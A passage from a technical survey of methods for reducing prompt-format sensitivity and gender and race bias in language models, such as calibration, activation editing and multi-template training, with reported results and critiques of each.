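The correction also makes each answer depend on the other inputs. The input with a probability of 0.7 gets "no" here, but it would get "yes" in a batch with an average of 0.4. Other people's inputs are irrelevant to the question, so this is a new spurious influence, though a large and stable batch keeps it small. For inputs that arrive over time, Zhou, Wan and colleagues update the average after every batch:

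$$\hat{p}^{\,n+1}_{\text{run}} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{p}^{\,n}_{\text{run}} + \frac{1}{n+1}\,\hat{p}^{\,n+1}$$

Here $\hat{p}^{\,n+1}$ is the average for the newest batch and $\hat{p}^{\,n}_{\text{run}}$ is the running average so far. They found about ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results.

On 13 classification tasks, with one solved example per label in the prompt, Batch Calibration raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for the small PaLM 2 and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the large one. But the large model's accuracy fell on two tests of whether a pair of sentences are paraphrases, from 73.2% to 70.4% on one and from 82.6% to 79.6% on the other. In each dataset, one label is clearly more common than the other, which may have contributed to the drop.

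A user with some labelled examples can use them to choose a strength $\gamma$, which multiplies the average before it is subtracted. A value of 0 means no correction, 1 subtracts the full average, and values between or above these subtract part of it or more than all of it. Choosing $\gamma$ this way raised the small model's average from 74.3% to 75.3%.

Seleznyov and colleagues tested Batch Calibration on eight newer open models and 52 tasks. It raised average accuracy for all the models and significantly reduced the spread across formats for six. They then removed examples until the most common label made up 90% of each task, and ranked five methods by a measure that treats the labels symmetrically. Batch Calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while the uncorrected prompt's improved from 2.9 to 2.7, so the uncorrected prompt did better than Batch Calibration when the labels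 were very unequal. Someone who knows roughly how common each label is could instead choose a cut-off that gives each label about that share of the answers.

Batch Calibration is well suited to correcting bias from the prompt format, because every input in the batch has the same format, but it does little to correct gender bias. If a model's scores for "surgeon" are too low for women and too high for men by the same amount, the errors cancel in the average of a batch with equal numbers of women and men, so the correction leaves the gap in place. Calculating separate averages for women and men would shrink the gap, but it would also remove from the scores any real difference in how many women and men are surgeons.

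### Averaging over formats and option orders

Another approach is to ask the same question in $N$ formats $f_1, \dots, f_N$ and average the probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, f_i)$$

In tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, averaging the probabilities across formats significantly reduced the spread for four of the eight models, but it also lowered accuracy. They found that a single bad format could spoil the average. For example, if three formats favour "yes" with a probability of 60% and a fourth gives it only 5%, the average is 46% and the answer becomes "no".

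A majority vote would still give "yes", and it needs only the model's answers. On ten tasks, voting reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. The spread fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. These models varied little to begin with, so a user has to decide whether reducing the spread by one or two points justifies running the model several times per question.

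The order of the options in a multiple-choice question allows a more exact correction. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four are enough if each option appears once in every position. Suppose the log-probability of an option is the sum of a score $c_o$ for its content, a preference $b_k$ for its position and a constant that is the same for all options in that run. Averaged over the four orders, each option gets

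$$c_o + \frac{b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4}{4} + \text{constant}$$

The position term is now the same for every option, so it cannot affect the choice. Suppose there are two options, the content favours X by 0.5 in log-odds, and the first position adds 1 to whichever option is there. X gets a probability of 82% when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds over both orders gives 0.5, so X gets 62% and is chosen.

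The cancellation is exact only if the model's preference for a position does not depend on the question or on the content in that position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, who moved all the correct answers to one position, also proposed a version that needs less computation. According to Zhou, Wan and colleagues, this version estimates the preference from reordered questions. A program can then subtract the estimate from the scores of other questions without running them in every order.

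### Penalising unstable answers

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, found that models were less accurate with prompts that made their answers more sensitive to small changes in the input. Across models and prompts, the correlation between sensitivity and accuracy was −0.88. They therefore proposed sensitivity-aware decoding, which lowers a label's score if that score is unstable:

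$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\left[\alpha P(y \mid x) - (1-\alpha)\, s\right]$$

The penalty $s$ is the variance of the label's score over several altered copies of the input, and $\alpha$ sets how much the probability counts relative to the penalty. Suppose "surgeon" has a probability of 0.55 and a variance of 0.30, and "nurse" has 0.45 and 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.5$, "surgeon" scores 0.125 and "nurse" 0.20, so the answer changes from "surgeon" to "nurse".

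Even if stability correlates with accuracy, the more stable label can be wrong. The method did poorly when Lu and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding in 75 combinations of model, task and prompt. Even its best result in each combination was more accurate than greedy decoding in only 25 and less accurate in 44. With prompts that included an instruction, Flan-T5-11B, the strongest model in the comparison, lost accuracy on every task, by up to 10.5 points.

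Lu and colleagues recommend the method mainly for prompts without instructions, but on those prompts it won and lost 11 times each. Its largest gain overall, from 37.6% to 53.1%, was on a task with two labels, so it raised the model from below chance to about chance. In Seleznyov and colleagues' later comparison of five methods, a simplified version that replaced random tokens had the worst average rank.

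### Checking each word with a second model

Batch Calibration and sensitivity-aware decoding choose from a fixed set of labels, so they cannot correct a story or a reference letter. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, corrects free text as the model writes it. A process reward model is a model that scores each step of a piece of work instead of only the result. Here a step is a word, and the scorer is GPT-4o-mini with a prompt asking it to rate the word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency. Raheem compared three ways of using it:

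- In best-of-N selection, the generator proposes several words and the judge picks the one with the best combined score.
- In critique and revision, the judge explains what is wrong with a word whose fairness score is below 0.8, and the generator tries again, up to five times.
- In self-audit, the generator checks its own word against eight written principles and replaces it if it finds a violation.

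The main test had 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences with one missing word, designed to invite a stereotype. These are the average fairness scores in English:

| Generator | No correction | Best of 8 | Critique and revision | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.916 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.521 | 0.920 | 0.567 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.527 | 0.511 | 0.865 | 0.675 |
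| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.883 | 0.653 |

Critique and revision also gained 0.25 to 0.30 in Urdu, and fluency rose. Best-of-N selection did not help the three small models, because their eight candidates were nearly identical.

These scores are weak evidence that the revisions reduced bias. The same judge guided the revisions and gave the final scores, and no person rated the results. Revision continued until the judge accepted the result or the attempts ran out, so a high score was close to guaranteed.

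The scores also don't measure invariance. In one prompt, where nurses turn to the new lead surgeon and the model continues with a pronoun, "him" scored 0.30 for fairness and "her" scored 1.00. A model that always called surgeons "her" would do very well on this prompt but would be as one-sided as one that always wrote "him". A test with counterfactual pairs would show whether the method reduces the influence of gender or just reverses the stereotype.

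In a test with only ten prompts, where the models wrote 20 words freely, critique-and-revision and self-audit raised GPT-4o-mini's fairness score from 0.46 to about 0.65. The small models lost much of their fluency, perhaps because stopping after every word disrupts a sentence.

Critique and revision took 1.08 generator calls and 1.15 judge calls per word. To save work, Raheem first prompted the generator for a yes-or-no answer on whether the next word could reinforce a stereotype, and ran the full check only after a "yes". This gate reduced the judge calls to 0.51 but raised the generator calls to 2.21, so the total went up. Gemma 3 output "yes" for 95.5% of words, so the gate skipped very few checks.

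### Hiring gaps despite anti-bias instructions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited the activations instead. They first tested anti-bias instructions in a simple setting, where the instructions appeared to work. A model received a real résumé with a name that suggested the applicant's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), and decided whether to offer an interview. The prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed framework for fair hiring. The gap in interview rates between groups was close to zero.

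They then added details that a real employer might include. One version gave the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black applicants for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same résumés. For the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, gaps averaged over the four instructions reached 12 points, and gaps for some individual instructions reached 15. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

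Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the race gap in the Meta setting. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The instructions stayed the same throughout, so their success in the simple test did not predict their effect in a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description interacted with the anti-discrimination instructions. They deleted the phrases, but gaps of similar size remained.

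The reason for the failure is therefore still unknown. A stricter standard may bring more applicants close to the cut-off, where a small influence is enough to change the decision. The instructions may also have contributed, as Christian and Mazor found that instructions can make a model overcompensate. The main results all include an anti-bias instruction, so they do not show whether it helped cause the gaps.

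Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have revealed the effect.

Removing names did not fully solve the problem. One test added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, stood for Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory for White ones. The open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. An applicant's college also indicates something about prestige and region, so this comparison alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

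### Resetting a direction inside the model

Karvonen and Marks's correction relies on an observation from earlier research that a concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. A token's activations in a layer form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for texts about men and texts about women tend to separate along some direction, moving the points along that direction changes the information about gender.

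They found the directions using short decision scenarios from an earlier study, written by a language model. For each attribute $d$ (race or gender) and each layer, the procedure was:

1. Run the scenarios for both groups and average the activations over all tokens, which gives two means, $r_{d,+}$ and $r_{d,-}$.
2. Subtract one mean from the other, and divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of the activations in that dimension. This prevents a few dimensions with large values from dominating.
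3. Scale the result to length 1. This is the direction $u_d$.
4. Find the midpoint between the groups along the direction:

$$b_d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle r_{d,+}, u_d\rangle + \langle r_{d,-}, u_d\rangle\right)$$

The brackets $\langle v, u\rangle$ stand for the projection, which is how far the point $v$ lies along the direction $u$. While the model reads a résumé, a program replaces every activation $v$ with

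$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\left(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\right)u_d$$

Affine concept editing moves each activation, for every token in every layer, to the midpoint along the race and gender directions. It leaves everything at right angles to those directions unchanged.

An example with two dimensions and one attribute illustrates the effect. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) for men and (1, 1) for women, and both dimensions have a standard deviation of 1. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The group means project to 6.4 and 1.4 along $u$, and the midpoint is $b = 3.9$.

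Now suppose the same résumé produces (5, 5) with a man's name and (2, 1) with a woman's. Their projections are 7.0 and 2.0, so the edit subtracts 3.1 times $u$ from the first and adds 1.9 times $u$ to the second:

$$(5,\,5) - 3.1\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (3.14,\,2.52)$$

$$(2,\,1) + 1.9\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (3.14,\,2.52)$$

The two versions are now identical, so the rest of the network processes them the same way. The correction removes the whole difference here because the name moved the activation exactly along $u$. Any difference in another direction would remain.

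A simpler edit, zero-ablation, sets the projection to 0 instead of the midpoint. Both versions would then become (0.8, −0.6), so they would still match each other but would be far from either original. In early trials, zero-ablation worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

With affine concept editing, the gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The directions came from short artificial scenarios, but they also worked on real résumés, with different companies and with the stricter hiring rule. They also reduced the gaps between the colleges, which suggests that race contributed to those gaps. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) generalised less well. Karvonen and Marks report that the earlier method removed about half of the bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the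 prompt template changed.

To check the effect on ability, they ran the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU with and without the edit:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The loss is small for three of the models, but the 3.7-point loss for Gemma-3 12B is harder to accept. In settings without bias, the edit changed the share of applicants who got an interview by at most 1.8%.

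These results are average rates, so decisions that flipped in opposite directions could cancel out. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and the scenarios usually lacked a detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks could not apply the edit to the closed models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

The measured gaps may also be out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. Among OpenAI's models, the race gap was 2.1 points in favour of White applicants in 2023, 0.6 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and undetectable in 2026. But Karvonen and Marks showed that a gap absent in one setting can appear in another. The gender gap seems more persistent, since Hoffstedde and colleagues reported in 2026 a preference for female names in both finance and healthcare.

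### When the direction carries relevant information

The edit removes everything along the direction, including information the task needs. In medical diagnosis, for example, it would hide the patient's sex. Because the edit happens at run time, a developer can switch it off for such tasks.

Removing a direction can also weaken other concepts that partly share it. For example, if the texts about men used to find the gender direction mention engineering more often, the difference between the group means will contain some engineering as well as gender, and the edit will weaken both. If the angle between two directions has a cosine of $c$, removing one leaves the other with $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length, or 87% when $c = 0.5$. Finding the direction from scenarios that differ only in the person's race or gender reduces this problem, but cannot prevent it if the model itself represents two concepts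 in overlapping directions.

Later tests of related methods have been less encouraging. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tried suppressing demographic directions in models that recommend products such as films. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the measure of gender bias in the activations from 0.007 to 0.001, but the recommendations became more sensitive to gender, with that measure rising from 0.400 to 0.499. Reducing bias in the activations therefore does not guarantee fairer output. Changing the prompt reduced the output sensitivity slightly, from 0.400 to 0.380, and did not change the measure of bias in the activations.

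In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra (2026) set individual neurons to zero if they reacted differently to different demographic groups. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing at most 40 neurons preserved 99.49% of the model's performance on tests of reasoning and knowledge. But it increased bias in some cases and reduced it in others, with no overall reduction. This may be partly because the method, like zero-ablation, switches a signal off instead of moving it to a neutral value.

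In *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026), researchers tried to make Gemma-3-4B answer prejudiced statements with better ones. They found a direction from the last token of each text, added it to the model's activations at one layer and reviewed 47 outputs by hand. They attributed 11 failures to entanglement, where the edit also affected other content, and 5 to leftover bias. For example, the edit removed the gender from "Boys are careless" but kept the insult, producing a statement that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility.

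*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) used the same approach to subtract a direction associated with following a user's suggestion and similar cues. This reduced the bias modestly. On the same questions without the cue, the edited models were right 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% after an edit of the same strength in a random direction. So the subtraction also removed something the models used to answer correctly.

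None of these studies repeats Karvonen and Marks's experiment; they differ from it in task, model size, how they find the direction and where they apply the edit. The most plausible reasons for Karvonen and Marks's better results are the closely matched scenarios, the neutral midpoint and the edits at every token and layer, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

### Updating the weights when a risk score is high

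The most invasive correction changes the weights during use. Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, propose a method called CAP-TTA for stories that drift into toxic or prejudiced language:

1. The model writes a segment of 128 tokens.
2. Three classifiers score it for toxicity, and a program averages the scores.
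3. If the average exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3, the program takes ten training steps on a small batch of harmless texts. It changes only a low-rank adapter.
4. The model writes the next segment with the updated adapter.
5. At the start of the next story, the adapter returns to its initial state.

With so few steps, their size matters. For weights $\phi_t$, each step is

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \alpha_t P_0\, g_t$$

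where $g_t$ is the gradient (the direction of change that most increases the error), $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $P_0$ scales each weight separately. The entry of $P_0$ for weight $i$ is $1/(I_i + \lambda)$. $I_i$ measures how strongly that weight affects the model's output probabilities, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with $I_i = 10$ therefore moves about a hundredth as far as one with $I_i = 0.1$ for the same gradient, so the update avoids large changes where the model is most easily disturbed. Shen and colleagues calculate $P_0$ once, in advance, from harmless text. An update then took 0.84 seconds, compared with more than 5 seconds for two standard training algorithms.

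Shen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 300 toxic story openings and scored the outputs with three classifiers that had not been used to trigger the updates. The average bias score fell from 0.452 to 0.443, a drop of about a twentieth of the standard deviation between outputs. They report a significant improvement in fluency but not in this score. With other settings, the bias score fell to 0.437, the same as for a version of the model that corrects itself by reasoning, and the text was more fluent than that version's.

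The settings mattered more than the method. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 gave a score of 0.469, which is worse than no correction, and writing eight segments instead of four gave 0.420. In the human evaluation, a majority of five raters judged 2 of 20 stories biased with CAP-TTA and 3 of 20 without it, a difference too small to be evidence of an effect.

Even a more effective version would miss much of the bias in decisions about people. The trigger checks each text on its own for toxic content, which a polite rejection of a job applicant doesn't contain even when the decision is biased.

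## Training on varied prompts, swapped attributes and worst-served groups

A developer can correct a model during training instead of at test time. The developer can show it many wordings of each task, add copies of the training examples with the protected attribute swapped, or minimise the loss on whichever group the model serves worst.

### Many wordings of each task

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a base model on tasks written as instructions, with the correct answers. A template turns each example into a prompt. Each dataset usually gets one template, so the model may learn to do the task only in that wording. *PAFT* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with a fixed prompt do badly on unseen prompts. It instead draws prompts at random from a varied set during training.

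Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared several ways of training on varied prompts. They trained four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, covering tasks such as question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis. They tested the models on 11 datasets from types of task not used in training, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset had several human-written prompt templates. For example, one test question is about why someone could not see a cinema screen. Depending on the template, the model is asked for the most plausible cause, for help choosing between two options, or for the more likely ending of a sentence.

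Training proceeds in batches, groups of examples whose gradients the program averages before it changes the weights. Sadrieh and Štefánik built the batches in four ways:

- Single template: each dataset has one template throughout.
- All shuffled: all templates and examples go into batches at random.
- All in one batch: every wording of an example goes into the same batch.
- One at a time: each batch uses only one template, and other batches use the others.

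### Two objectives that reward consistency

They also tested two methods that add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. PPCL, from Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, penalises differences between the model's output distributions for two wordings of the same input:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reworded}} + \lambda_3\, \text{JS}(p, q)$$

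The first two terms are the ordinary losses for the two wordings, and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each term. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and about 0.10 if a model gives "surgeon" 90% in one wording and 50% in the other, with the rest on "nurse". Qiang and colleagues developed the method for voice assistants, which have to recognise a request to set an alarm even if the software mishears a word. The method recovered 59% of the performance lost to rewording in identifying the user's intent, and 69% in picking out details such as the time.

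CoIN, from Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, works on the model's internal representations. Let $h$ be the representation of a prompt with its answer, $h^+$ that of the same input and answer under a reworded instruction, and $h^-_j$ those of other inputs with different answers. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoIN}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h,h^-_j)/\tau}}$$

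where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.05. With one negative example, the loss is 0.69 if both similarities are 0.8, but only 0.13 if the similarity to the reworded version rises to 0.9. Training therefore pulls rewordings together and pushes different questions apart. In the original tests on Alpaca, an early open model, CoIN raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points over ordinary training on the same data.

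### What the comparison found

Sadrieh and Štefánik scored the answers with Rouge-L, which measures how much wording the model's answer shares, in the same order, with the correct answer. If the correct answer is "A tall person was sitting in front of me" and the model writes "A tall person", the score is 0.5. The worst-template score is the average, across test datasets, of the score for each dataset's lowest-scoring template. Each cell gives the average score, then the worst-template score.

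| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
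| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.643 / 0.530 |
| Four solved examples, no training | 0.457 / 0.296 | 0.660 / 0.469 | 0.192 / 0.056 | 0.375 / 0.211 |

On Llama3.2-1B, training with one template per batch raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363. Longer training explains little of this gain, because five passes through the single-template data reached only 0.242. But on Llama3.1-8B, most multi-template methods lowered the worst-template score.

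The gap between the best and worst templates remained large, at 40% to 57% of performance depending on the method. When the published scores are averaged over the four models, the gap is about 57% for single-template training and about 42% for one template per batch. Noise may inflate the gap somewhat, since three of the test datasets have only 56 to 104 questions.

PPCL and CoIN rarely beat the simpler methods. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, but its lead over shuffling was only 0.005. Sadrieh and Štefánik advise trying one template per batch or shuffling first.

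The choice between those two is less clear. In his master's thesis, which used the same models and test tasks with somewhat different training, Sadrieh found that shuffling gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. Putting all wordings in one batch gave the highest worst-template scores on both small models, a better result than the paper's verdict suggests, although its best-template scores were lower. The statistical tests resample the test questions, so they do not account for differences between training runs. The evidence for using many templates is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a particular way of arranging them.

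The thesis also found that adding templates helps less and less, and that choosing one good template is no substitute for training on several. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B had the same best single template on only about 30% of the datasets.

The measured gain also depends on the scoring. When Sadrieh and Štefánik had the models rank the given options instead of writing an answer, training with one template per batch raised Llama3.2-1B's worst-template accuracy only from 40.3% to 41.8% and did not raise Qwen3-0.6B's. Guessing would get about 42% on these datasets. Much of the gain in Rouge-L may therefore come from writing answers in the expected form, not from solving the task under more wordings. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L because ranking can hide changes in what a model would write, and the improvement is still real for someone who uses the written answer.

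### Conflicting gradients

To find out why mixing wordings in a batch might do harm, Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated a separate gradient for each template. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients for two wordings of a question are

$$g_1 = (4,\, 3), \qquad g_2 = (4,\, -1)$$

The gradients from the two wordings agree on the first weight but have opposite signs on the second. Their average is (4, 1), so the second weight moves a third as far as it would under the first wording alone, and in the wrong direction for the other wording. The cosine similarity is still 0.63 because the gradients agree on the larger component.

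The real gradients looked similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54 in both Llama models. But at least two templates gave gradients with opposite signs for 57% of the trainable parameters in the small model and 64% in the large one. Averaging the gradients cancelled 18% to 20% of their length. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt.

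These percentages overstate the conflict. A parameter counts as contested if even one template's gradient has the opposite sign from the others, however small that gradient is. If the signs were random, 97% of parameters would be contested with six templates. The measurement also doesn't prove that the conflict causes the sensitivity.

The thesis tests this more directly with a method called Prompt-TIES. It drops the smallest 20% of the entries in each gradient, picks the sign with the larger total for each parameter, and averages only the gradients that have that sign. Without the first step, the example above gives (4, 3) instead of (4, 1). On the two small models, Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance between templates in the scores for individual questions. On the 8B models, which Sadrieh trained with low-rank adapters, the advantage disappeared.

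Even on the small models, the worst-template scores did not improve to match. This can happen because different questions have different worst templates. The gap between the best and worst template was on average 54% smaller when Sadrieh compared the templates' average scores than when he compared their scores on individual questions. Answers can also be consistent but wrong. In one of six questions he examined by hand, the Prompt-TIES model gave the same incorrect answer under every template.

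### Why the added objectives did not generalise

PPCL and CoIN each improved the quantity it targets during training, but the improvement did not carry over to the test.

Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar a model's representations were for two wordings of one question than for different questions. At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, the difference was 0.74 to 0.79 for CoIN and at most 0.063 for any other method. At the last token of the prompt, where the model starts to answer, CoIN's lead was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and it had no lead on the Llama models. This is probably because rewordings in CoIN's training pairs share an answer and the contrasting inputs have different ones, so a model can satisfy the objective simply by representing the answer it has just read.

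Sadrieh tried applying the loss at the end of the prompt on the two small models, but this did not solve the problem. Although the difference at that position rose to 0.61, the average Rouge-L score fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B and 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B. Giving rewordings similar representations is evidently not enough to improve the answers.

PPCL reduced the divergence between templates on familiar tasks, at least for the Llama models. On Llama3.2-1B, the divergence was 0.024 with PPCL, 0.032 with shuffling and 0.109 with a single template. Training on varied templates already removes most of the divergence on familiar tasks, so PPCL reduces it only a little further. On unfamiliar tasks, the divergence with PPCL rose to 0.088, above the 0.070 with a single template.

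### Few-shot prompting as an alternative

A user who cannot train a model can put solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). With four examples, the untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 0.660, better than single-template training (0.634) and one template per batch (0.653) but slightly worse than shuffling (0.668) and CoIN (0.673). Its worst-template score also ranked third of the five. On the other three models, few-shot prompting did worse than any of the training methods.

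The comparison on Qwen3-8B favours few-shot prompting in one respect, because the solved examples came from the test datasets, while the trained models had never seen those tasks. But a user who has four solved examples can use them in the same way. Few-shot prompting makes every prompt longer, whereas training is done only once, so training is more worthwhile when a model will handle many requests.

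These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly from tasks with short answers, so they may not hold for frontier models or for essays and long chains of reasoning. Sadrieh and Štefánik also used CoIN's original settings, and tuning them might narrow the gap between CoIN and the simpler methods.

### Swapping the protected attribute

The usual way to change the training data for protected attributes is counterfactual data augmentation, in which a program uses a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she" to create a swapped copy of each sentence. Suppose the data contain 90 sentences about male surgeons and 10 about female ones. Adding the swapped copies gives 100 of each, so gender no longer helps to predict the occupation. Swapping each sentence with a probability of one half gives about 50 of each without enlarging the dataset. Training only on the swapped copies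 gives 10 sentences about male surgeons and 90 about female ones, which reverses the correlation, just as swapping every biography at test time reverses the gap. This may still help a model if its earlier training taught it the original correlation.

Swapping words can produce sentences that nobody would write, such as "He gave birth to twins". Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that training on unnatural text weakens a model's language ability. They have a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then filter out the sentences whose meaning is most uncertain to the smaller target model, for example the top 30%. In tests on five small models, from BERT to Llama-3.2-1B, they report less bias than with plain swapping and no loss of language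 ability. However, the larger model could add its own stereotypes.

One of their measures is StereoSet, which counts how often a model prefers a stereotypical completion to an anti-stereotypical one. A score of 50% means no overall preference. Such scores are harder to improve on larger models. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) filtered stereotypes out of a text collection, balanced it with swapped copies, and fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the resulting text. The data became less biased, but the models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks.

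Görge and colleagues also point out that several earlier studies compared a model fine-tuned on debiased text with the original model, so any change could come from the fine-tuning itself. A fair comparison would also include a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same text without the debiasing.

Rewriting can also break correlations that have nothing to do with people. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, aim for training data in which a spurious feature $B$ gives no information about the answer $Y$:

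$$P(Y \mid B) = P(Y)$$

If 80 negative film reviews and 20 positive ones contain a negation, a model can learn to treat "not" as a sign of a bad review. Rewriting 60 other positive reviews to include a negation, for instance by changing "remembering" to "cannot forget", brings the positive count to 80 as well. Sun and colleagues had a language model find such features and rewrite the examples.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B on the cases McCoy and colleagues had built to expose reliance on word overlap. Accuracy rose modestly, from 69.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 72.3%, and Gemma-2-9B also improved, from 65.5% to 67.0%. On examples from the same source as the training data, Llama's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.8%, as one would expect when a model stops using a feature that is informative there.

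### Minimising the loss of the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can neglect a small group at little cost. Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, changes the objective and can leave the data as they are. For a model $f$ with weights $\theta$ and a set of groups $\mathcal{G}$, it looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(f(x;\theta),\, y)\right]$$

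where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. Suppose 90% of the surgeons in the training data are men:

| Model | Loss for men | Loss for women | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.355 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training selects model A and worst-group training selects model B, but neither objective requires invariance. A model can have the same loss for women and men and still change its answer when only the gender in a biography changes.

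The objective can also fail in large networks. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, explain that a network that fits all its training examples perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so minimising the highest group loss does little to improve it. The poor results for some groups appear only on new examples. Stopping training early or penalising large weights more strongly prevented this perfect fit, and worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

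RobustDebias, from *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026), is a recent version for social bias. A small extra network groups the training sentences by their internal representations and gives more weight to rarer kinds of bias. Training then concentrates on the largest losses within the groups. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, on 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion. Its StereoSet score was 59.15 with the ordinary objective and 52.25 with RobustDebias, and its score for choosing meaningful words rose slightly, from 83.78 to 85.35.

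Both versions used the same sentences, so the comparison avoids the flaw that Görge and colleagues describe. But the groups are kinds of sentence, sorted partly by whether they concern gender, race or religion. The objective does not compare women with men, so it does not guarantee better treatment for whichever the model serves worse.

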